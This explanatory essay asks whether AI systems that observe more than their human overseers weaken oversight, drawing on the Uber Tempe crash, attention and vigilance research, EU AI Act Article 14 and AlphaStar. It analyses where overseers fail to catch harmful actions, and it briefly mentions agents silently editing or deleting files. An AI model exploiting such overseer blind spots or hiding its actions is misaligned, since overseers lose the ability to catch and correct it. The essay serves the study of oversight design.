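# Does giving AI systems wider observation than humans undermine human oversight?

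## What wider observation is and what an overseer has to do

The human overseer of an AI system is responsible for noticing what the system does, judging it and, if necessary, stopping it. The overseer often has less information than the system. An AI controlling a plant may read every sensor on the site while its operator looks at a few screens, and a coding agent may load a codebase that no single engineer has read in full. Wider observation means that the AI receives more information about the relevant state of the world than its overseer does, or receives more of it at once.

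On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a lidar unit (a laser scanner that measures distances in a full circle), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its one operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The design relied on the operator at that point, but she was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

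The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, so the difference in sensors may not be to blame. Still, the car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than four seconds before the point at which its design relied on the operator to intervene. Even then, the software was built to hold back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. Uber said the delay was meant to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

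We need a few definitions to determine whether, and under what conditions, giving AI systems wider observation than humans undermines human oversight.

### State, observation and partial observability

The state of a situation is everything about it that affects what can happen next. In Tempe, that included the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the grip of the road surface, and where the pedestrian meant to go. An observation is the information about the state that an agent receives at a given moment. A human or artificial agent is under partial observability when its observations do not reveal the full state.

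An agent in state *s* observes *O(s)*. If two different states *s* and *s′* produce the same observation, so that *O(s) = O(s′)*, the agent cannot tell from that observation which state it is in. Intelligence can only help it guess which is more likely.

Nearly everyone sees only part of a situation nearly all the time, and so does the AI. Lidar, for example, can't measure a pedestrian's intention. An AI has a strictly wider view than its overseer when it can tell apart every pair of states that the overseer can, plus some pairs that the overseer can't. In real cases, each side usually sees something the other misses. The operator in Tempe could not have measured the distance to the pedestrian, but if she had looked up, she would probably have recognised a person walking a bicycle, which the software failed to do.

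Memory also matters, because an agent can often work out from a series of observations what a single one leaves open. For example, an object that is a little further left in every frame is probably crossing the road. A system can receive much of the state and still use it poorly, as the Uber software did. Whenever that software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where the object was going.

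### Four ways to see more

An AI can observe a larger area than a person, watch more things at once, measure them more precisely or update its observations more often. Any of these advantages can occur alone, though they often occur together and are then easy to treat as one.

Coverage is the number of sources that reach the agent. Suppose a controller has a leak detector under the floor and the operator has no instrument there. The controller has wider coverage even if the detector reports only "wet" or "dry" once an hour.

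Simultaneity concerns how much arrives together. A guard and a monitoring program may have the same sixteen camera feeds at the same quality. The guard looks at one and then another, while the program processes all sixteen in every frame. (Some game-playing AIs have had this advantage over human opponents, who must move a camera around the map.)

An operator and a controller can read the same boiler thermometer with different precision. The operator sees a needle in the green part of a dial. The controller receives the value 81.37 degrees and can compare it with the 81.12 of a minute earlier, a rise too small to see on the dial.

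Refresh rate is how often new information comes in. A shop manager's stock dashboard might update every fifteen minutes, while a purchasing agent receives the same figures, rounded the same way, every second.

A machine can observe more than humans in one way and less in another. According to *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against human champions, used data from an onboard motion sensor, while the human pilots flew by video from the ground and could not feel the aircraft accelerate. But Swift's camera refreshed 30 times a second, compared with 120 for theirs. Swift also responded in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 on average. This delay between receiving a signal and acting on it, called latency, measures how fast an agent reacts rather than how much it observes. The difference matters for oversight because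 an overseer may struggle to keep up with a fast system even when it sees no more than they do.

### The access gap and the uptake gap

An AI's extra information can fail to inform the overseer's judgement in two ways. In an access gap, the overseer never receives the information. In an uptake gap, the overseer receives it but cannot attend to, remember or interpret it in time.

Showing the overseer more information closes an access gap. If the operator doesn't know about the leak under the floor, an engineer can wire the detector to a lamp on the control panel. But the guard with sixteen feeds already has every feed on the wall, and a seventeenth would leave less attention for the others. A smaller or better-arranged display, more time, or more people can help the guard. A designer who responds to every access gap by putting all the data on the screen may therefore turn it into an uptake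 gap, even though the system looks transparent on paper.

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, produce both gaps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a conscientious overseer of an agent would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it selects, the arguments it passes to them, its plans and changes of plan, its exchanges with other modules and the content it produces. Most of this is an uptake problem, because the material is dense and arrives faster than anyone can review it. Some of it is an access problem, because components can change or disappear before the overseer looks, and agents may edit or delete files silently. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and their list is better evidence of how much overseers would have to follow than of how often they fail to do so.

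The Tempe crash fits the scheme only in part. The missing alert was an access gap. But the pedestrian was on a lit road in front of the windscreen, and the operator failed to use an adequate view: she could have seen the pedestrian but was looking elsewhere. The NTSB described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watching a machine that usually works become less attentive. It also faulted Uber for removing a second operator from the car.

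### Noticing, understanding, deciding, acting

An overseer has to notice that something is happening, understand what it means, decide whether to step in, and then act. Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for the first two stages together with anticipating what comes next.

All four take time, and there is a limit on how much time they can take. The intervention window, *W*, is the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment when nobody can stop or undo it any longer. For an overseer to prevent the harm,

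*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *W*

The first sign counts from when it appears in anyone's data, including the AI's.

The Tempe crash allows a rough estimate of *W*. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. From 45 mph it would then need about 22 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at constant speed. So the last chance to stop short of the pedestrian came about 1.1 seconds before impact. *W* was about 4.5 seconds counting from the first detection, at 5.6 seconds before impact, but only about a tenth of a second counting from when the software registered an imminent collision. If an alert driver needs two seconds for all four stages, she has time to spare if she starts at the first detection, but she can't avoid the crash if she waits for the software to register an imminent collision.

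Wider observation can therefore help or hinder the overseer. A system that detects a hazard early shortens the time the overseer takes to notice it, provided the system reports it. Otherwise, the overseer may remain unaware until the window has closed, which is the access gap measured in time. An uptake gap mostly lengthens the noticing and understanding stages, for example when the overseer must open forty files one by one to learn the reason for an action. If the AI uses its wider view to act sooner, or in several places at once, *W* itself may shrink.

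Meeting the timing condition is necessary for prevention but does not guarantee it, because a prompt overseer can still be wrong or powerless to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes the overseer's capability from the intervention's feasibility. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness to act, situation awareness, and coordination where several people share the job. Feasibility depends on whether an intervention is available at that moment, whether it addresses the risk, and how much effort, money or delay it requires. A control-room operator who understands the problem but lacks permission to shut the line down fails at the fourth stage.

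### Before, during and after the action

How tightly the condition binds depends on when the overseer comes in.

When oversight comes before an action, the system waits for approval, which gives the overseer as much time as they need and more than any other arrangement does. But approval may not cover the details of what the system does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level arguments that the agent later passes to a tool. If the agent asks only after an irreversible step, the paper calls this notification rather than control.

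Waiting for approval also costs money, which gives an organisation a reason to ask for fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and letting the others continue. Once the human has answered, the system should check the suspended steps against current telemetry (the measurements and logs it reports about itself) before running them, because conditions may have changed since the observation on which the overseer based the approval.

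Overseers have the least time when they must intervene while an action is under way. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes intervening in continuous control, as with cars, aircraft and farm machinery, from intervening in separate decisions, such as insurance reimbursements or warehouse orders. A reimbursement can usually wait in a queue for an hour, but an overseer may have only seconds to intervene in a moving car, and stopping it abruptly may itself be dangerous.

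Oversight after an action can sometimes undo the effects, but otherwise it can only improve later actions. It also works only if someone carries it out. Uber could review footage of its operators at work, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. For AI agents, reading the finished product is a weak form of review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make errors at rates and in patterns that inspecting outputs alone does not reliably catch, and that people therefore need to assess what an agent does while it runs.

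Human judgement also shapes AI systems through training. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of a model's behaviour and adjust the model towards what the raters preferred. The timing condition hardly applies here, because no single action is at stake and the rater may have plenty of time. But a rater who approves of something because they could not see what was wrong with it teaches the model to do it again. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into the systems that people then have to oversee.

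### What EU law requires, and from when

The most prominent legal statement of the overseer's task is in the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest requirements apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

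- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

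These duties match the four stages fairly well and add a warning about automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. But Article 14 does not include a timing condition or require the overseer to see what the system sees. A provider could supply the monitoring screen and the stop button and still leave an uptake gap between them, though it would be hard to call that oversight effective.

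As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and the administration of justice. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

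The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and shows the rest as still in development. So engineers don't yet have a harmonised standard for what effective oversight means in an interface.

Even when the dates arrive, Article 14 may not cover many of the systems that observe the most. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, a status that depends on the product or the intended use. The classification does not depend on how much an agent observes. A coding agent with access to all of a company's files could therefore fall outside Article 14, while a narrow program that scores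 school applications is covered.

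## How much a person can watch and hold in mind

Under Article 14, an overseer is expected to monitor a system well enough to detect anomalies. Attention and memory limit how well anyone can do that. Psychologists have been measuring these limits since the 1940s, mostly with simple tasks such as counting basketball passes or following dots on a screen. In nearly all of these experiments, everything the participants needed was on display, so their failures belong to the uptake gap.

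### Noticing the unexpected

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, analysed the reports of 192 people who had each watched a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer silently counted one team's passes, either as a single total or, in a harder version, as separate counts of bounce and aerial passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman carrying an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds.

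Overall, 46% of viewers failed to notice the event. Half of the videos superimposed see-through images, as older experiments had, which made the scene harder to follow, but a third of viewers missed the event even in ordinary footage. When the counting task was harder, 45% of viewers noticed the event, compared with 64% when it was easier. In a further test, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of twelve viewers still missed it.

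Which team people watched also affected what they noticed. Of those following the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The choice of team made little difference to noticing the umbrella woman, whose pale clothes matched neither. Simons and Chabris concluded that people more readily notice an unexpected event that looks like what they are attending to, but granted that people might instead notice it because it looks different from what they are ignoring, which would explain the result equally well. Either way, an overseer with a checklist may overlook an AI's next failure if it doesn't resemble those on the list.

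Viewers are unlikely to have seen the event and then forgotten it. In an earlier experiment by Becklen and Cervone, which Simons and Chabris cite, the film stopped while the umbrella woman was still halfway across the court, and only 7% of viewers mentioned her. Nor were people looking in the wrong place, since the gorilla and the umbrella woman crossed the path of the balls and players that viewers had to follow.

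Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers that tested for it in radiology. In the best known, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. The result matters for oversight even if a radiologist loses nothing by ignoring a gorilla, because an overseer can't know in advance which oddities are harmless.

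The counting task causes many of the misses. In the original umbrella film from the 1970s, 22 of 28 people who were following the game missed the woman, while people who simply watched always saw her. An overseer with no other duty might do as well as the people who simply watched, at least for a few minutes and with one screen.

### Noticing a change

Unlike the basketball viewers, overseers usually know that something may go wrong. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) tested observers who knew what kinds of change to expect. Ten observers in each experiment looked at 48 colour photographs of real scenes. The screen alternated between a photograph and an altered copy in which one thing had moved, disappeared or changed colour. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. The observers pressed a key when they found the change.

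Viewers took 0.9 seconds on average to find a change when the blanks were removed. With the blanks in place, they took 4.7 seconds if the change affected something other people had mentioned when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds if it affected something nobody had mentioned. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find, although they were obvious afterwards.

Rensink and colleagues' explanation is that a change in a steady picture normally draws the eye because it produces a small signal of motion where it happens. A blank makes the whole picture flicker, which swamps that signal, so the observer has to search item by item. Showing each image for longer made no significant difference. People found the change much faster when they were given a word beforehand that named the changed part of the scene, so the changes must have been visible all along.

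Monitoring tools often create such blanks when a dashboard reloads or an operator switches feeds. The 10.9-second figure comes from photographs, and a good control panel would flag the change. Still, 10.9 seconds just to notice a change is nearly twice the 5.6 seconds between the car's first detection of the pedestrian in Tempe and the impact.

### Following several things at once

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested whether people can attend to several moving objects at once or must switch between them. In their task, which psychologists still use, the experimenter briefly marks a few of a set of identical objects as targets. All the objects then move about at random, and the participant has to keep track of the marked ones. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that a person switching attention from target to target would get at most about 40% of answers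 right. Their participants got 87% right. People can therefore track a few things at once, though far fewer than machines can.

Later experiments repeatedly found a limit of about four objects, and some researchers concluded that the visual system has a fixed number of trackers. *How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007) tested that idea by varying the objects' speed. Observers watched sixteen green circles and set the fastest speed at which they could follow one to eight targets for about five seconds. The top speed fell with every target added, by 30% between one and two, whereas four fixed trackers would have kept it constant up to four targets and lowered it only after that. When observers were tested at the speeds they had set, their accuracy was about 94% regardless of the number of targets.

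Plotted against the logarithm of the number of targets, the speeds fell on an almost perfect straight line that reached zero at about eight. A line with that endpoint has roughly the form

*v*(*n*) ≈ *v*(1) × (1 − log₂ *n* / 3)

where *v*(*n*) is the top speed for *n* targets. Each doubling of the number costs a third of the speed at which the person could follow a single object. Four targets leave a third of it, and eight leave nothing.

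It is less clear why speed matters. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* notes a rival explanation, that people mix up faster objects because they pass close to one another more often. *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* tested this by keeping the objects far apart. The top speed at which people could track two targets was still much lower than for one, which favours the view that people divide a limited supply of attention among their targets.

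Because of this trade-off, the number of systems one person can watch depends on how fast they change. The curve comes from people tracking circles, not software agents, so it shouldn't be used to set staffing levels. But someone who copes with six slow processes could plausibly manage only one or two when they speed up. The failure may also be abrupt. Alvarez and Franconeri observe that when people try to follow four targets at a speed they could manage for one, they seem to lose all four.

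### Holding the pieces together

Overseers have to keep several facts in mind at once to understand what they have noticed. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at seven items, plus or minus two. Cowan (2000) reviewed the later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* and argued for a lower figure of three to five, averaging about four. He thought Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

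Memory capacity is measured in chunks. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters *fbicbsibmirs* can remember four chunks instead of twelve separate letters. Miller's figure of seven came from tasks in which people could group items or rehearse them silently. Experimenters find about four when they prevent this, for example by making people repeat a single word aloud while the items appear, or by presenting too much at once for people to group.

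Cowan lists seven positions that oppose this number, including that memories fade with time rather than running out of room, that different kinds of material have separate limits, and that there is no special short-term store at all. The disagreement matters in practice because if sounds and pictures draw on separate capacities, an overseer could hold more in mind by hearing some of the information instead of seeing it all. If there is a single central limit, this would not help.

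An engineer checking an agent's change to a payment system needs to keep in mind what the customer asked for, what the function used to do, what it does now, and which other service calls it. Those four items already reach Cowan's limit, so if the other service also counts in a different currency, she has to drop something or look it up again. Four is probably generous, because Cowan excluded tasks in which people must use the same capacity to store items and work on them, as she must. Notes and open windows help by keeping the facts available outside her head, but checking them takes time. This works well in a code review but poorly in a moving car, where there is little time to look things up.

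### Long watches and rare events

A gorilla experiment takes minutes, but an overseer may have to keep watch for a whole shift. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators should stay on watch. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his test, in which a pointer moved around a plain white dial one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip.

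People missed more skips after the first half-hour, and kept missing them for the rest of the two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored their performance. So did a telephone message encouraging them to try harder, although waiting for the call had made them perform worse. Another group also watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Telling them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point had no effect. This suggests that reminding overseers how important their job is may not keep them attentive.

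But the decline is easy to exaggerate. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, presents results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from roughly 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Watchers in all three missed a fair number of signals from the start.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which treats every look as giving the watcher an impression of some strength, stronger on average when a signal is present. The watcher reports a signal if the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, or *d′*, measures how well the watcher can tell signals from everything else:

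*d′* = (mean impression with a signal − mean impression without one) / standard deviation

People may detect fewer signals because their sensitivity (*d′*) has fallen, or because they have raised their criterion and become more reluctant to report anything, in which case false alarms fall as well. Broadbent and Gregory found a higher criterion and no loss of sensitivity in experiments published in 1963 and 1965. J. Mackworth and Taylor found in 1963 that sensitivity did fall, even in a version of the task where the criterion could play no part. Jerison and Pickett suggested the same year that watchers sometimes just stop attending to the display. This lowers both detections and false alarms, and is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes. The cause matters to a designer because feedback or rewards might correct an over-cautious criterion, but an overseer who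 has stopped attending probably needs a break or an interruption.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, who varied the share of trials with a target between 2% and 36%. Detections and false alarms both increased when targets were more frequent.

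The largest numbers come from *Airport Scanner*, a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that difference may be because players had seen the rarest items too few times to recognize them easily. People who oversee reliable systems have the same problem, because they see few failures.

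Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets: people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up each search sooner. Some of the misses are hasty key presses, which people can catch if the task lets them correct their last answer. This suggests a simple remedy for an approval screen, which is to let people change their last decision, though that can't help once the action is irreversible.

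Making an AI more reliable can make its overseer worse at catching its harmful actions. If one system does something harmful once in ten actions and an otherwise identical system does so once in a thousand, the second will cause far less harm in total, but its overseer will probably miss a larger share of its harmful actions.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks from typing to perception and memory, and estimated that people perform them at around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second, given the actions available.

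The information rate of typing is the number of characters typed per second multiplied by the information in each one. A fast typist at 120 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, types ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit given the text before it, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. This calculation counts only differences that change the text, so it ignores how hard the typist hits a key or whether they blink between letters.

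Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected to that restriction in 2025. They argued in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out the processing people need to control their bodies. For example, a typist's fingers make continuous small corrections that never appear in the text. Zheng and Meister can answer that they were measuring something else, and the two sides seem to me to disagree mainly about what should count as the brain's speed.

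The operator's 10 bits per second measures the information in a person's choices, so it isn't comparable to the millions of bits per second that a plant's sensors may produce. Human senses also take in vastly more than 10 bits per second, and an AI that reads a million measurements to set one valve would also score low by Zheng and Meister's method. If one action in a hundred deserves a veto, each of an overseer's verdicts carries only about 0.08 bits on average. An overseer's decisions therefore need few bits, and the hard part is finding the few inputs that matter to them.

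The estimate is evidence that a faster connection would not be enough. Zheng and Meister suggest, half-jokingly, that sending language through a brain implant may eventually be almost as fast as a phone call.

### What expertise and gist can rescue

People cope with crowded scenes better than this might suggest, partly because experts store larger chunks. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master replaced about four times as many pieces as a beginner when the positions came from real games, but almost all of that advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The master's advantage came from knowing more patterns, not from having a larger memory. By the same reasoning, an experienced operator may recognize a dozen alarms as the result of one tripped pump, yet may do no better than a trainee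 when an AI produces a combination nobody has seen before.

Practice helps with attention too. Alvarez and Franconeri cite evidence that expertise and playing video games raise the number of objects people can track. Of viewers who had first practised on two similar clips, 48% noticed the woman in the umbrella film, compared with 21% of those who had not practised.

People can also grasp the gist of a scene without attending to each item. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds, and people judged correctly whether they contained an animal 94% of the time. Experts seem to learn to get the gist of images in their own field. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a chest X-ray shown briefly before an unrelated detection task drew radiologists' attention towards the side with a nodule, but had no such effect on untrained people.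 When radiologists were asked to find the nodules in these brief images, their accuracy was 64%. So a glance can give an expert an idea of where to look, but it is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

A person can also get the gist of a scene and still miss the details that oversight often depends on. Rensink's observers surely had the gist of every photograph, but they needed many seconds to find a railing that had moved. An overseer can probably tell at a glance that a plant is in an emergency shutdown, but may not notice that one valve out of sixty is in the wrong position.

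### A watcher with forty regions

An invented example shows how these limits combine with the intervention window. A watcher is responsible for 40 regions of a large display and looks at them in a fixed order, 1.5 seconds each, so she returns to every region once every 60 seconds. At a random moment something goes wrong in one region and stays visible for 6 seconds. The probability that she begins a look at that region during the event is 6/60, or 10%. In general, for *N* regions, looks of *τ* seconds and an event of *d* seconds,

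*P* = *d* / (*N* × *τ*), up to a maximum of 1

| Regions | Time between looks | 2-second event | 6-second event | 30-second event | 60-second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 s | 13% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 30 s | 7% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 60 s | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 80 | 120 s | 2% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

A system that processes all 40 regions of the display at once always has the event in view. A person watching the same 40 regions will also get to any event that lasts a minute or more, though more slowly, so she risks missing only shorter ones.

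Expertise can change the inputs. If familiar patterns let her take in four regions at a glance, she needs ten looks instead of 40, and her chance of looking during a 6-second event rises to 40%. She could also look more often where she expects trouble. Checking ten risky regions every 30 seconds and the other thirty every 90 seconds would take the same total effort. If 80% of events happen in the risky regions, her overall chance rises from 10% to about 17%. If events are spread evenly, it stays at 10%, because the lower chance in the thirty regions cancels the gain in the ten.

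These figures overstate her chances, because they count every look as a success if it begins before the event ends. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible when the 6 seconds are up, and she needs 4 seconds to understand, decide and act. Her look then has to begin within the first 2 seconds, and her chance with 40 regions drops to about 3%. If the harm becomes irreversible in 4 seconds or less, she cannot stop it, even if she has only one region to watch.

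## What a full-map view gave game-playing AI

A StarCraft II player has much the same problem as the watcher with forty regions. Two armies fight over a large map, and the screen shows only one part of it in detail at a time. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar, a program that played with a full-map view and beat two professionals. DeepMind then built versions that had to move a camera, as people do. Comparing the versions is one of the few ways to find out what a wider view gives an AI when much else about the system stays the same.

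### Hidden units and a small screen

In a standard match, each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and starts with a base and about a dozen workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses for buildings, research and an army. A player loses when they have no buildings left.

Choi (2020), one of AlphaStar's developers, explains in the thesis *AlphaStar* that players see enemy units only within a certain distance of their own units and buildings. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so they have to send scouts. Even in the areas they can see, they get full information only about the section on their screen, while a small overview map shows everything else in outline. The game also runs continuously, so players must plan, look around, respond to surprises and give orders at the same time.

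DeepMind's full-map view gave AlphaStar a list of all the units its side could see, with their properties, without requiring it to move a camera. Enemy units in the fog stayed hidden. If two states *s* and *s′* differ only in the position of one of those hidden units, then *O(s) = O(s′)* for both AlphaStar and a human player. If the states differ in the health of a visible unit outside the human's camera view, AlphaStar can tell them apart at once, but the human has to move the camera there first. Since the human could look anywhere AlphaStar could, this disadvantage is closer to an uptake gap than to an access gap.

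### Ten wins with the full map

In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It won all ten. DeepMind published the results on 24 January 2019. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, the only combination AlphaStar had trained for. MaNa was one of the best Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg.

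*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of the matches, presents the program as slower than its opponents. The program averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, though TLO's rapid-fire hotkeys inflated his figure. It took an average of 350 milliseconds to act after an observation.

DeepMind acknowledged that human players must manage an "economy of attention" when they decide where to point the camera, and that AlphaStar did not have to. But it also reported that AlphaStar "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals, and took this as a sign that the program had an implicit focus of attention. This is weak evidence that AlphaStar shared the human limit, because while it fought in one place, it still received full details of every other place its side could see, whereas MaNa had only the overview map for those places.

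### A version with a camera

After the matches, DeepMind trained two new agents against the same pool of AI opponents. One had the full-map view. The other had to move a camera and could see and act only on the part of the map shown on its screen. The camera agent became almost as strong as the other, exceeding 7,000 on an internal version of StarCraft II's player rating. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals because it made better decisions, not because of its click rate, reaction time or wider view.

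However, the internal rating came from games against other AI agents. In the one published game against a professional, in January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version that had trained for only seven days.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) considers three explanations for that loss. The prototype may have struggled to control the camera, it may have needed more training, or AlphaStar may have had an exploitable flaw all along that MaNa discovered in his sixth game. One game can't settle which explanation is right, but Korzekwa mainly suspects the camera and the short training. The prototype seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army. It had also trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their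 training games against the ones that beat MaNa.

### Bursts of speed

Many StarCraft players objected that the averages hid how fast AlphaStar was when it mattered. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270. MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was also higher, at 615 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 495. But Korzekwa found that MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, which achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, while dodging, concentrating fire and disabling enemy units with perfect accuracy.

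Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of games between professionals. The players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he could not confidently say that anyone exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was just under 500 in the slowest of its wins against MaNa. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that the question is harder than many critics thought. However, he judged by eye which actions were part of combat, and he is not an expert player. DeepMind added a note five days after publication saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

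This speed is hard to separate from the wider view. A human player has to use some actions to move the camera, and Korzekwa leaves those movements out of his counts. AlphaStar could use all its actions to give orders. The wider view was also more useful to AlphaStar because it could control units in several distant places at once, which Korzekwa says it did to great effect against MaNa.

### What the camera cost

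Later in 2019, DeepMind tested a new version of AlphaStar on the game's public ranking system, where most opponents did not know they were playing a program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes this version's interface, which DeepMind designed in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher.

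| | Matches of December 2018 | Version tested later in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Full details of all visible units | Full details inside the camera; only owner, type and position for enemy units outside it |
| Action limit | Looser; average of about 280 a minute | At most 22 different actions in any five seconds |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | About 110 ms to respond, plus an average of 370 ms between observations |
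| Conditions | Protoss only, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Result | 10–0 against two professionals | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

AlphaStar chose in advance when to look next, so it took almost half a second on average to respond to anything that happened just after an observation.

The new version still received a list of up to 512 objects instead of the picture a person sees. The list included facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon a visible unit can attack again. AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map. It could also aim more accurately than a human at places outside the camera view, though less accurately at places within it. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, because it had first learned by imitating human games.

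TLO, who advised the project and co-wrote the paper, said that the new version "doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when he did several things at once. This would be expected if a full-map view mainly helps with simultaneous events. The new AlphaStar's best rating was 6,275, as Protoss, close to the 6,336 that TLO averaged over 200 recent games. An earlier version had clearly beaten him in December, but the change in view may not fully explain the difference, because DeepMind had also tightened the action limit and TLO had not played his usual race in December.

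Vinyals and colleagues also measured the cost of the camera more directly. They took agents that had only learned to imitate human games and had them play against the game's built-in Elite bot. Agents without the camera restriction won 96% of their games, and agents with it won 87%. (The paper gives the same two percentages for a different comparison, before and after extra training on games won by strong players.)

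The paper's rating model allows a rough estimate of what this difference would mean in a direct match. It gives the probability that player 1 beats player 2 as approximately

*P* ≈ Φ((*r*₁ − *r*₂) / 400)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 96% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 700 points over the bot, and 87% to a lead of about 450. The difference of 250 points would give the agent with the wider view a 73% chance of beating the one with the camera.

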